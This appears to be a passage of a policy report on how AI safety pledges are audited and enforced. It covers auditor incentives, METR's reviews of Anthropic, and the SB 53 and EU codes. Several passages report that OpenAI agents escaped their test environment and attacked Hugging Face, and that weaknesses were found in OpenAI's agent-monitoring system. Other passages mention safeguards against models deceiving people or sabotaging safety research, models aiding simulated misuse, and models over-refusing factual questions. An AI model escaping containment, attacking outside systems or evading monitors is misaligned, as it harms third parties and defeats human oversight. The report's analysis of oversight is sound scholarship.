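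In 2023 the technology company TrustLab searched six platforms for disinformation in Poland, Slovakia and Spain, and found that it made up the largest share of results on X, formerly Twitter. The ranking was tentative because the study was a pilot and depended on the choice of search terms. But it gave officials an estimate of how much disinformation a user was likely to find, which years of reports had not done.

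### One questionnaire for every AI developer

In October 2023, the G7, a group of seven large democracies, agreed a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of the Hiroshima process. In February 2025, the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, opened a reporting system based on the code. Companies answer questions in seven areas, including how they identify risks, secure their systems and handle incidents, and the OECD posts the answers online. About 20 organisations had submitted answers by that spring.

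The main advantage is that a reader can find several companies' answers to the same question in one place and see who has not answered. However, the OECD doesn't verify the answers, and most questions require a description instead of a number. Two developers can both reply that they red-team their models before release, even if one used five contractors for a week and the other used a hundred for three months. The respondents also differ widely, from OpenAI and Google to telephone companies such as KDDI in Japan and TELUS in Canada, which mostly use AI to run their networks and serve customers.

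A better template would have fields for quantities that a later reviewer could check, such as the number of days outside testers had with a model before its release. The experience with disinformation suggests that companies would leave some fields blank, but even the blanks would be useful because journalists could ask about them.

### Scores from outside, and judgment by rivals

Wang and colleagues used public documents to score companies on the White House commitments, and other researchers did the same for the safety frameworks. These researchers don't risk losing a client, so they can give a company 13% and publish the result the same day. But they depend on donors or universities for funding, and they can judge only what a company has published. A low score may lead the company to disclose more, or only to have a lawyer add the missing wording to its documents.

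Competitors can judge much more, because they know how the work is done. The American nuclear industry's institute, funded by its members' fees, sends teams to each plant about every two years. The teams include engineers from other power companies, who can tell whether a control room is safe or only tidy. They rate the plant and report the rating confidentially to the company's chief executive. In *Hostages of Each Other* (1994), Joseph Rees attributed the system's strength to the operators' fear that another accident at any plant would ruin them all.

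But embarrassment among peers has limits. The institute had criticised the management of the Peach Bottom plant in Pennsylvania for years with little effect. Federal regulators shut the plant in 1987 after learning that operators had been sleeping on duty. Because the institute kept its ratings confidential, people living near the plant could not use them to demand change.

AI developers have tried peer review on a small scale. In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran safety tests on each other's public models, with some of the usual safeguards relaxed, and published the results. Each company reported findings that were slightly embarrassing for the other, which suggests the reviews were candid. Anthropic reported that two OpenAI models cooperated too readily with simulated misuse, and OpenAI found that Anthropic's models refused to answer up to 70% of the questions in one test of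 factual accuracy.

Testing a rival's public model doesn't reveal how the rival trains its models or guards them against theft. Companies are reluctant to share these details with competitors, partly because they are valuable and partly because antitrust law makes close cooperation risky. Ajeya Cotra observes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that AI companies find private sharing so hard that they mostly learn about each other's safety work from public documents. Cotra works at the evaluator METR but wrote in a personal capacity.

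### The White House accord

The accord of 29 September 2026 relies on auditors instead of peers, although an industry executive drafted it. According to Stan (2026), in *'This is a start': Zuckerberg drafted the Trump AI accord*, the idea came out of a conversation between Mark Zuckerberg and House Speaker Mike Johnson, who sat next to each other at a state dinner for Chinese President Xi Jinping. Zuckerberg then discussed principles with Jensen Huang of Nvidia and circulated a draft before the executives' lunch with President Trump. Huang helped gather support, and administration officials helped shape the text.

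Six companies signed the accord. Basu lists them as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, while later reports name SpaceX, which owns xAI. Satya Nadella of Microsoft and Jeff Bezos of Amazon attended the lunch, but neither company signed, so two companies that develop AI models and run much of the world's cloud computing have made no commitments under the accord. Stan gives no reason for their not signing. Microsoft is unlikely to object to such pledges in general, since it signed the Paris declaration six weeks later.

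The accord asks for controls on the models, internal monitoring, independent audits and board oversight, according to Free Press Journal's *US President Donald Trump, Tech Giants Sign 'Morally Binding' Frontier AI Safety* (2026). The design is sensible because each layer can catch what an earlier one missed. If engineers switch off a safeguard to meet a deadline, the monitoring team should notice. If the team's manager tells it to keep quiet, the auditor should find out, and the board can then act on the findings.

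The layers of oversight can all fail together because the same company appoints the people in each of them. At Meta, Zuckerberg holds a majority of the votes, so he can replace the directors who are supposed to oversee him. The accord also set no penalties or deadlines, so for its first two months a signer that had done nothing could say it was still preparing.

The White House published the dates on the evening of 3 December, after the six companies met the president's AI task force. *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* (Stan, 2026) lists five commitments, because the controls have two stages.

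| Layer | Deadline | What remains undefined |
|---|---|---|
| Technical controls | Announce a roadmap and timeline by 31 December 2026; have minimum internal standards in place by 31 January 2027 | Who decides whether a company's standards are strict enough |
| Internal team to monitor model safety | Form it by 31 December | How large it must be, and whether it can stop a release |
| External auditor | Hire one by 31 December | Who qualifies, when the audit ends and what the public will see |
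| Independent board committee | Aim to hold a meeting to review compliance by 31 January | Who counts as independent, and what happens if no meeting takes place |

The dates are an improvement, since on 1 January anyone can ask each company to name its auditor, but the answer may not show how thorough the audit is. A company could truthfully report that it had met the deadline whether it hired a general consultancy on 30 December to confirm that a monitoring team exists or engaged specialists to attack its safeguards for six months.

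The schedule also gives the board committees very little to review. An auditor hired on 31 December would have one month before the committee's target date, and there is no deadline for finishing the audit. At their first meetings, the committees will therefore probably rely on the companies' own staff, so their reviews will be closer to self-reports.

The White House's AI task force may still fill the gaps. It has asked the president's science advisers for a report that covers "model control and accountability", according to Gold (2026), *White House's AI task force gets to work*. The task force adopted its charter on 15 October and has 120 days, so it should finish around 12 February 2027. By then the companies should already have chosen their auditors. The task force has no statutory authority, according to Stan (2026), *Trump names four officials to lead his Super Intelligence Force*,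 so it couldn't force them to choose again. The new deadlines also carry no penalty, as Faisal (2026) points out in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

### Auditors who work for the audited

Even a competent auditor has a reason to be lenient when the company it audits can replace it. Its choice looks roughly like this:

an auditor gains by hiding a breach if the future profit it would lose by reporting it > chance of detection × penalty

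Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $1 million a year from a client and expects to keep it for five more years. If honestly reporting a breach creates a 60% chance that the client will switch to another firm, an honest report costs the auditor an average of $3 million in lost profit. If a false report has a 10% chance of being discovered, the penalty would have to exceed $30 million to keep a purely self-interested auditor honest. Conscience and concern for reputation restrain many auditors, but a company that wants a lenient report can look for an auditor who is less restrained by them.

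The best evidence comes from factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. The state required certain polluting plants to have an outside auditor measure their emissions each year. Each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan tested a different arrangement in *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors* (2013). For a randomly chosen half of 473 plants, they assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central pool. Other engineers repeated the measurements at some of the plants. In the second year, these auditors also earned more for accuracy.

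Under the old system, auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the limit for particles in smoke, but the repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Many of the false readings were just below the limit, as one would expect if auditors were trying to help plants pass. Auditors in the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a plant as compliant. The plants then reduced their pollution, presumably because they expected the regulator to receive accurate reports.

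The experiment changed several things at once, so it can't show whether random assignment, central payment or the repeat measurements mattered most. Smoke is much easier to measure than the safety of an AI model. If auditors misreported a number that any engineer could check with an instrument, they could misreport a judgment such as "adequate safeguards" even more easily.

Bond ratings show a similar effect. Moody's began charging the companies whose bonds it rated in 1970, while Standard & Poor's charged investors until 1974. John Jiang, Mary Harris Stanford and Yuan Xie compared the two agencies' ratings of the same bonds in *Does It Matter Who Pays for Bond Ratings?* (2012). Standard & Poor's gave lower ratings than Moody's while investors paid it, but the difference disappeared after it started charging issuers. The raters stayed in the same profession and used similar information, so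 their source of income is a likely explanation.

An auditor can also depend on a client for other business. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for the audit and $27 million for other services. After Enron collapsed amid accounting fraud, Congress banned accounting firms from selling most consulting services to companies they audit, required the lead partner to rotate every five years, and created a board to inspect auditors.

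The European Union has copied some of these remedies for online platforms. Its disinformation code became part of the Digital Services Act system in July 2025, and the largest platforms that follow it must pay for a yearly independent audit. An auditor can't serve for more than ten years in a row or accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't have sold the platform related services in the previous year. These rules reduce the auditor's incentive to please the platform but don't remove it, because the platform still picks the auditor.

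The White House accord has no such rules, but a signer can adopt its own. Anthropic says in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they evaluate or depend on it financially. It has named METR, the biological-risk non-profit SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture as evaluators. Accenture is a difficult case because in December 2025 it announced a joint business group with Anthropic to help clients adopt Claude. Accenture is far too large to depend on that business for its survival. But Enron wasn't essential to its auditor, Arthur Andersen, as a whole either, and the office that handled Enron's account still had a great deal to lose.

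The six signers could apply the lesson of Gujarat by paying for audits through a common fund. A body that none of them controlled would assign the auditors at random, and a second team would repeat part of each audit without warning. But very few organisations can test the most advanced models, so random assignment might mean choosing among three or four. Repeat audits would be easier to introduce because they need only one other competent team.

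### METR inside Anthropic

METR's work at Anthropic is the best-documented example of a review with access to internal data. METR's access was fairly modest at first. For its *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic supplied redacted and unredacted drafts of its own analysis, along with other material. METR acknowledged at the time that its methods would not hold up if a developer tried to game the review.

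METR (2026) was blunter about the next report, from February 2026, in which Anthropic argued that its models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. Anthropic had relied on a small survey of its staff and had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with the conclusion based on the report alone. It agreed because of other evidence, including its own tests of the model.

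Between 12 August and 29 October 2026, METR investigated a more sensitive question: how much AI was speeding up the development of new AI at Anthropic. The answer matters to Anthropic because its safety framework sets a threshold for dramatic acceleration, and to everyone else because faster progress leaves less time to make models safe. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that the work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff. METR interviewed about 15 Anthropic employees and studied internal data on benchmark scores, computing power, headcount and the use of AI. It accepted no payment, but Anthropic gave it free use of its models, mostly for data analysis.

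Mowshowitz (2026) quotes METR in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* as calling its access "unprecedented". This access included data on individual stages of training and the company's forecasts for a future model. However, Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that METR lacked unrestricted access to internal systems and unreleased models.

METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though a true figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised METR. The main public evidence is an index that combines scores on many benchmarks. Anthropic's scores on it had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other analyses of the data gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers'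 models gave 1.4. METR guessed that AI caused about 80% of the current acceleration, and was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain it.

#### Two versions of "almost twice as fast"

METR could also compare Anthropic's public and private accounts. In its August report, Anthropic said that AI had sped up its research considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes the private version as less certain. Its central estimate was just under two, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though the company added that exceeding two overall "seems plausible". METR calculated from figures in the private report that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

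According to Cotra (2026), *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, the policy applies once Anthropic observes or expects progress at twice the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much, if AI is a plausible cause. Readers of the public version, which gave a figure of 1.97, would have concluded that the company was below this threshold, while readers of the private version, which gave 2, would have concluded that it was at the threshold and might have crossed it.

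METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but finds it plausible that those models had already crossed the early warning threshold. Cotra, who did not work on the assessment or see the unredacted report, read the evidence as showing that the company had crossed it by November. According to Cotra, Anthropic had said in a securities filing early that month that it "may imminently meet" the threshold.

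The public sentence was arguably true, since 1.97 is less than 2. No outside scorer could have faulted it, and an auditor with a checklist might have passed it. METR noticed the problem because it had both versions and understood the subject well enough to see what the wording left out. This is a strong reason to give reviewers internal documents.

#### What the public could not see

Anthropic could redact any non-public information from the published assessment. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the company removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Bot Mutiny lists the missing material as key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and disclose that material had been redacted, and it added a table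 describing what it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic said it wanted to withhold confidential information that "could accelerate other AI developers". That concern is reasonable and not only commercial, because a detailed account of how AI speeds up research could help competitors race faster. But Anthropic could give the same reason for withholding evidence that embarrassed it, and outsiders could not tell which was the real reason. They have to trust METR's description of the redactions and its judgment of the redacted evidence.

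Another limit, which got less attention, was that Anthropic dropped one of METR's planned checks midway through the project, before METR had reached any conclusion. The check would have covered how Anthropic divided its computing power between making models more capable and making them safer. Anthropic may have had a harmless reason, such as the difficulty of deciding which experiments count as safety work. Still, outsiders needed this same information about OpenAI to judge its broken promise of 20%, and only a reviewer with inside access could verify it.

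The terms have changed from one engagement to the next. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) was based only on the company's internal report, and Anthropic could have vetoed its publication, though it made no redactions. Under the arrangement announced on 15 October, six METR employees have company equipment, desks and access much like that of Anthropic's own risk staff. 春夏冬 (2026) reports in the Japanese news article *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限* that Anthropic cannot veto publication of their risk analysis. It can still require redactions of some sensitive findings, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Most of the acceleration study took place before this access began.

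### Is METR independent enough?

Amodei has compared evaluators such as METR to the government supervisors who work inside some banks. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) rejects the comparison completely. METR itself says that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. It has about 35 employees, while Anthropic has thousands. It refuses cash from developers but accepts tokens that could be worth millions of dollars. Gyges also traces part of METR's funding, through a programme at the research organisation RAND, to a foundation whose main funders have invested in Anthropic.

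The objection about tokens is weaker than the one about social ties, because METR needs the tokens to do its work and can't sell them without destroying its reputation. In accounting, an auditor who had lived with or dated someone at the client would usually have to step aside. During the acceleration study, one member of METR's team discussed a job with Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. METR disclosed this and had a colleague without the conflict review that person's work. This is good practice, but the same small group of people will keep moving between evaluators and developers because hardly anyone else has the skills.

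METR's record is better than its critics might expect. It has said publicly that one Anthropic report did not support its own conclusion and that another understated how fast research was accelerating. Mowshowitz notes that METR's team had not expected to find much acceleration, so it apparently changed its mind because of what it saw. A sceptic could reply that METR still agreed in both cases that the risk was low, and that criticising a host's reasoning is easier than telling it that its product is dangerous. There is no published case yet in which METR found a high risk at Anthropic and the company disagreed.

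The objection about power is the hardest to answer, because Anthropic invited METR in and can ask it to leave, whereas a bank can't dismiss its supervisor. METR acknowledges that its willingness to criticise redactions could affect its future access to companies. The power to end the arrangement matters more here than the source of the money. Banks pay fees that fund the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, one of their main American supervisors, but they can't switch to a gentler one just by refusing to pay. Gyges suggests that Anthropic could at least have signed a contract giving an auditor enforceable powers beyond the right to publish.

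Cotra argues for a different safeguard. She thinks companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are still too imprecise to verify, so evaluators should mostly produce new evidence and publish as much of it as they can. Outside scientists could then check the evaluator's reasoning, and a company would gain less by choosing a friendly evaluator. METR came close to this standard when it investigated how OpenAI's agents had broken into the AI platform Hugging Face, publishing its methods but not the prompts it had used. The Anthropic assessment was further from it because so much of the evidence was missing.

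Where secrecy is justified, someone other than the company and its chosen evaluator could still read the full text. Mowshowitz recommends that Congress subpoena the full text from Anthropic. A closed hearing would let legislators see whether the redactions protected trade secrets or hid bad news. However, few members could judge estimates of algorithmic progress without expert help, and documents sent to Congress sometimes leak.

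Reviewing several developers at once also makes a reviewer harder to pressure. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. If one of the four had withdrawn, readers would have noticed. METR also reported that the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions, other than any redactions it disclosed.

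Any review is soon out of date, whoever conducts it. METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation, spent three weeks testing the system that OpenAI uses to monitor its own AI agents, and found weaknesses in the version in use up to 21 July. OpenAI says it has fixed the ones that affected its live systems. Bot Mutiny reports that METR has not verified the fixes.

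## What happens when a pledge is broken

A reviewer who finds a breach can publish it, but a firm will usually change its conduct only if the finding has consequences. Most are informal. Journalists criticise the firm, employees or customers leave, or the organisers of the pledge expel it. Courts can impose more serious consequences, and recent laws in America and Europe give them more grounds to do so.

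### Bad press, departures and expulsion

Press criticism is the most common penalty and often the weakest. Hardly anyone reported on the companies that missed their 2020 climate targets. AI developers get far more attention, but it doesn't always deter investors. OpenAI never gave its superalignment team the computing power it had promised, and the bad press doesn't seem to have driven investors away. *Complaint* (2026), which the Florida Attorney General's Office filed in a lawsuit against OpenAI, puts the company's value at about $17 billion around the release of ChatGPT and at more than $850 billion less than four years later.

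Losing staff can hurt a company more, because few people know how to build or test the most advanced models. But employees don't always use this power to defend a safety promise. In November 2023 OpenAI's board dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, saying he had not been candid with it. Nearly all the staff threatened to follow him to Microsoft, and he was back within four days.

Customers leave when they notice a change and can switch easily. In January 2021, Facebook's messaging app WhatsApp asked users to accept a new privacy policy. Many wrongly believed that Facebook would read their messages, and the rival app Telegram reported 25 million new users in three days. WhatsApp postponed the policy for three months and then introduced it anyway. But users did not leave in comparable numbers in 2016, when WhatsApp began sharing their phone numbers with Facebook, two years after saying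 that the takeover would change nothing for them. Most breaches of an AI safety pledge would be even harder for customers to notice, because they happen inside the company.

Programmes seldom expel members for bad conduct, and Responsible Care had not done so by 2000. The UN Global Compact, under which companies promise to respect human rights and the environment, had removed more than 2,000 members by early 2011 for not filing their yearly progress reports. A company could stay if it filed a report, even one that described poor conduct. Organisers probably prefer to remove members for missing reports because a missing report is easy to prove and needs no interpretation.

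In 2016 the Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil, a certification body, suspended the certificate of IOI, a large Malaysian producer, after a complaint about forest clearance in Indonesia. The suspension hurt IOI because large buyers had promised their own customers certified oil, and Unilever, Kellogg and Mars stopped buying from it. IOI sued the Roundtable, dropped the case within weeks, and got its certificate back in August after agreeing to a plan to fix the problems.

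Few buyers rely on AI pledges when choosing a product. The Seoul text has no procedure for removing a signer, and Mistral stayed on the list after missing the deadline for a safety framework. Even if governments had removed it, a bank choosing a chatbot would probably not have noticed.

### When a promise becomes evidence

A firm can be taken to court over a pledge that no law required, because existing laws forbid misleading customers and investors and let people enforce contracts. The table lists the main legal routes in the United States.

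| Legal route | Who can sue | What they have to show |
|---|---|---|
| Deception, under section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act | The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) | A statement, omission or practice was likely to mislead customers who were acting reasonably, on a point likely to affect their choices |
| Securities fraud | Investors or the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) | The company misled investors about something important to them, usually knowingly or recklessly; investors must also show that they relied on it and lost money as a result |
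| Contract | The person who received the promise | The promise was definite, the person gave something in return or reasonably relied on it, and the firm broke it |

Facebook's privacy promises led to the largest penalty under section 5. In 2011 the FTC alleged that Facebook had told users it didn't share their personal information with advertisers, and then shared it. Facebook paid nothing in the settlement but accepted an order not to misrepresent its privacy practices. In 2019, after the FTC accused it of violating the order, the company agreed to pay $5 billion. The FTC usually can't fine a company for a first deception, so the main threat is a fine for deceiving people again.

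Deception law is harder to apply to safety pledges. A parent might choose a chatbot because its developer claims to test it carefully, but it is hard to argue that anyone subscribed because a research team was getting 20% of the company's computing power. The law also applies more readily to false statements about the present than to plans that were later abandoned. If a developer sincerely promises outside audits and openly cancels them a year later, it has broken its pledge, but it may not have deceived anybody.

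Most American states have similar laws, some with fines for a first offence. Florida sued OpenAI and Altman in June 2026 under a law that allows up to $10,000 for each wilful violation. If a court counted 100,000 misled subscribers as one violation each, the maximum would be $1 billion. The Florida Attorney General's Office includes the broken promise of computing power among its facts, though it dates the promise to 2022 instead of 2023. It also alleges that OpenAI squeezed the safety testing of GPT-4o into one week. But the statements it calls deceptive are broader, such as that ChatGPT is safe and adequately tested. The broken pledge mainly helps Florida argue that OpenAI knew those claims were false.

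California's case is more closely tied to what OpenAI said about its precautions. According to the California Attorney General's Office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the company assured the public that it tested experimental models under strict control and constant oversight. In July 2026 hundreds of its agents left their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, and OpenAI says it learned of this only when Hugging Face told it. The state calls the assurances misleading and alleges that OpenAI failed to follow its own policies. In *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance'* (Barmann, 2026), an OpenAI spokesman replies that the suit singles out one company over a challenge every major AI lab has identified. That might answer a charge that OpenAI was unusually careless, but it doesn't show that the assurances were accurate.

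The state has also found it hard to get evidence. OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing, but California says the company answered subpoenas mostly with blog posts, other public information and redacted messages. A journalist or campaign group would have got even less, because they can't issue subpoenas.

Investors tend to lose when they sue over a company's stated ideals, but do better when it has misstated facts. Shareholders of Hewlett-Packard sued after the chief executive, Mark Hurd, resigned in 2010 for breaking the company's ethics code. A federal appeals court rejected their claim in 2017 because such a code is "inherently aspirational". By contrast, Facebook paid the SEC $100 million in 2019 to settle a charge that it had told investors outsiders might misuse its users' data when it already knew that the political consultancy Cambridge Analytica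 had done so.

This matters more for AI now that Anthropic has listed on the stock market. People who bought shares in the offering can sue over an important falsehood in the registration documents without proving that the company knew it was false. Anthropic discussed its safety threshold for accelerating research in a securities filing that month, so its lawyers had good reason to check that passage more carefully than they would a blog post.

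Contract law is the least promising way to enforce a pledge, because a pledge to the public usually isn't part of a bargain with anyone. In *Barnes v. Yahoo* (2009), a Yahoo manager had promised a woman by phone to have fake profiles of her removed. A federal appeals court let her claim based on that promise proceed, but added that a general policy of monitoring content would not have been enough. An AI developer's pledge to "prioritise safety" is much closer to the general policy. A hospital buying the developer's system could avoid this problem by copying the developer's promises into the purchase contract.

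Even people who have given a company money can fail to hold it to its pledges in court. Elon Musk helped fund OpenAI as a non-profit and sued over its change of course, but a court had thrown out the claims by mid-June 2026, according to Faegre Drinker's *Artificial Intelligence Briefing* (2026).

### California's SB 53

California has made safety frameworks much easier to enforce. Senate Bill 53, signed on 29 September 2025 and in force since January 2026, is the first state statute aimed specifically at the safety of the most advanced AI models, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*. The law's main duties apply to developers of such models with annual revenue of at least $500 million.

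A covered company must publish a framework explaining how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and then follow it. A catastrophe means more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property damage (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog’s claim it violated California’s new AI safety law*). According to PolicyRisk, a website that summarises bills, the company must review the framework every year and publish any material change within 30 days, with a short explanation. It must also report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if they pose an imminent risk of death or serious injury (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents*).

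The law lets each developer choose most of its framework's content, so a developer that promises to test before every release takes a bigger legal risk than one that promises to test "where appropriate".

The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, and only the attorney general can seek it. According to an analysis for the California Legislature, amendments cut the maximum from $10 million and exempted statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion takes in $1 million every 26 minutes, so the fine alone will rarely change a decision about a launch. But a company that breaks several promises could owe several fines, and an official finding that it broke its own framework would help anyone suing it for deception.

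Insiders are most likely to notice a breach. Employees who suffer retaliation for reporting a danger can sue under California's AI safety law, according to Steptoe's *California Is Instituting New Compliance Obligations Under the First AI Safety Act*. But amendments to the law removed contractors from the whistleblower protections, even though developers often hire outsiders to test their models. The amendments also removed the public's access to risk assessments of models used only inside a company, so the state receives confidential summaries instead.

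In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated "high" for cybersecurity risk. Its framework called for special safeguards at that level, to stop a model from deceiving people or sabotaging safety research. The Midas Project alleged that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI answered that it needed the safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods, which it said this one could not. It conceded that the framework's wording was "ambiguous". It also conceded that it had no definitive way to measure such independence and relied on proxy tests.

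Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode said he found nothing ambiguous in the documents. Whoever is right, OpenAI wrote the framework, published its reading of the disputed clause alongside the model, and ran the tests that showed the clause didn't apply. A court could reject that reading, but only if someone brings a case. The attorney general's office told Nolan it could neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

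In September the California Attorney General's Office subpoenaed OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack and said it was also monitoring whether the industry complied with state law (*Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI*, 2026). But when it sued in November, the title page of its complaint cited the state's older laws on unfair competition and public nuisance. Those laws are broader, and the state can use them against conduct not mentioned in OpenAI's framework.

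### New York and Congress

New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, is similar after amendments that brought it closer to the Californian law. It will require large developers to publish and follow a safety framework and to report serious incidents within 72 hours. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, compared with $10 million and $30 million in the version legislators first passed. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027, so no developer could have violated it yet.

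The federal government could override both laws. In December 2025 President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order can't repeal a state statute. Congress has the power to override state laws, and its members have circulated two main proposals. A bipartisan House draft of June 2026 would require large developers to address and disclose catastrophic risks, and would bar states from regulating the development of AI models for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported that one safety group complained the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

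A Senate draft from September would go further. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, it would place a duty of care on AI companies and let the government block unsafe models, while also overriding state AI laws. Gold (2026) reported in *Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks* that senators disagreed about how far to go. Congress had not passed a comprehensive bill by mid-November, although OpenAI and Anthropic supported one.

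The effect of a federal law on existing frameworks would depend on what replaced the state duties. If Congress overrode SB 53 and imposed a duty of care, companies would have to meet a standard they hadn't written themselves. If it overrode the state laws and required only disclosure, responding to a broken framework could again fall mostly to journalists.

### European codes with a statute behind them

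The European Union has attached legal consequences to voluntary codes. A company that signs the code of practice for general-purpose AI can use the code to show that it meets its duties under the AI Act, at least until Europe adopts formal technical standards. The European Commission has said it will focus on whether signers follow the code, and it must consider a company's commitments under the code when setting a fine.

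Breaking the code is not an offence in itself. If a signer promised an outside evaluation of a new model and then skipped it, officials would ask how else the company had assessed the model's severe risks. They could fine it only if its assessment did not meet the act's requirements. The signer would have lost its simplest proof of compliance and would be in much the same position as a company that never signed.

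The disinformation code existed for years without the backing of a statute. In February 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed it as a code of conduct under the Digital Services Act, effective 1 July. The act requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess and reduce the risks they pose to society. The code is now a benchmark for whether they have done so for disinformation, and breaking the act can cost a platform up to 6% of its worldwide turnover. But if signers persistently ignore the code itself, the act provides only that officials may "invite" them to take the necessary action.

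A platform that leaves the EU's voluntary Code of Practice on Disinformation must still comply with the Digital Services Act. X left the code in 2023, and in December 2025 the European Commission fined it €120 million under the act for misleading verification badges and for giving the public and researchers too little access to data.

### Do firms promise less?

Legal force gives companies a reason to word their promises cautiously, and there is some evidence that they also make fewer. In June 2024 Canada tightened its competition law to require companies to back up their environmental claims with recognised methods. The Pathways Alliance, a group of large oil sands producers that had pledged to reach net zero by 2050, removed everything from its website and blamed the new law. The next year, the Royal Bank of Canada dropped a C$500 billion sustainable finance goal and cited the law as one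 reason.

Large platforms also reduced their commitments under Europe's disinformation code just before it gained legal weight. When signatories had to confirm their commitments in January 2025, these platforms dropped almost a third of the measures they had accepted in 2022, according to Democracy Reporting International, a research group in Berlin. The timing fits the theory that legal force makes firms cautious. But Meta was also ending its American fact-checking programme that month, as Donald Trump returned to office, and platforms might have cut back even if the code's legal status had not changed.

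The evidence from AI is mixed. The Future of Life Institute found that safety frameworks became fuller as legal deadlines approached, so the laws have at least led developers to write more. Some developers have weakened clauses since SB 53 took effect, though competition gave them a reason to do that anyway. OpenAI read its safeguards clause narrowly, which may be the most typical response because it lets a company avoid an inconvenient promise without deleting it.

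Removing a promise can leave readers better informed, as when an oil company deletes a claim it could never have supported. The harm comes when a developer that would have tried something difficult, such as a new method for detecting deception in its models, keeps quiet in case the method fails. SB 53 reduces that risk by exempting reasonable statements made in good faith, but it doesn't excuse a company for failing to do what it promised in its framework. A cautious developer might therefore put its proven procedures in the framework and describe its experiments elsewhere.

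Supporters of these laws reply that a legal minimum protects careful firms from being undercut. OpenAI lobbied against SB 53 in 2025, but in August 2026, a month after the Hugging Face attack, it asked California to extend the law. It wanted the state to require developers to monitor new models during training and testing, and to meet stronger cybersecurity standards. The company had just introduced its own safeguards, which it said caused "great cost and delays to frontier research". Without a legal requirement, a rival could skip such safeguards and avoid the expense and delay.

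Darren Kimura, who runs a company that sells AI control systems, told Quiroz-Gutierrez that such rules could also create a "moat" around established developers, though he accepted that they might still be necessary. Much of this objection does not apply for now, because startups below the $500 million revenue threshold are exempt from the most expensive duties.

Developers could try to solve the problem by agreeing on common precautions, but they might be sued for keeping the agreement. A lawsuit filed in September 2026 accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI of illegally coordinating to slow AI development, possibly harming paying subscribers, according to AP's *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement* (2026). Developers wouldn't need such an agreement if a statute required all of them to take the same precautions.

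SB 53 provides this protection only where it specifies what a company must do. Every large developer has to report a dangerous incident within the same number of days, so none gains by being slower. But each chooses its own tests and safeguards, so a careful developer can still fall behind one whose framework promises very little. Tyler Johnston, founder of the Midas Project, said the law's minimum is to "basically just adopt a voluntary safety plan of your choice", be honest about it and stick to it.

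## How pledges are revised, weakened or abandoned

A developer that must follow its own safety plan can still rewrite the plan. Under SB 53, it has 30 days to publish a material change, so weaker terms can apply for weeks before outsiders read them.

Some pledges need revising as technology changes. When Anthropic published the first safety framework in 2023, AI models were mostly chatbots. They now browse the web, run code and act on their own, which brings new risks. But a pledge that a company can change at will is little more than a description of its current plans.

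### Why a promise to pause is hard to keep

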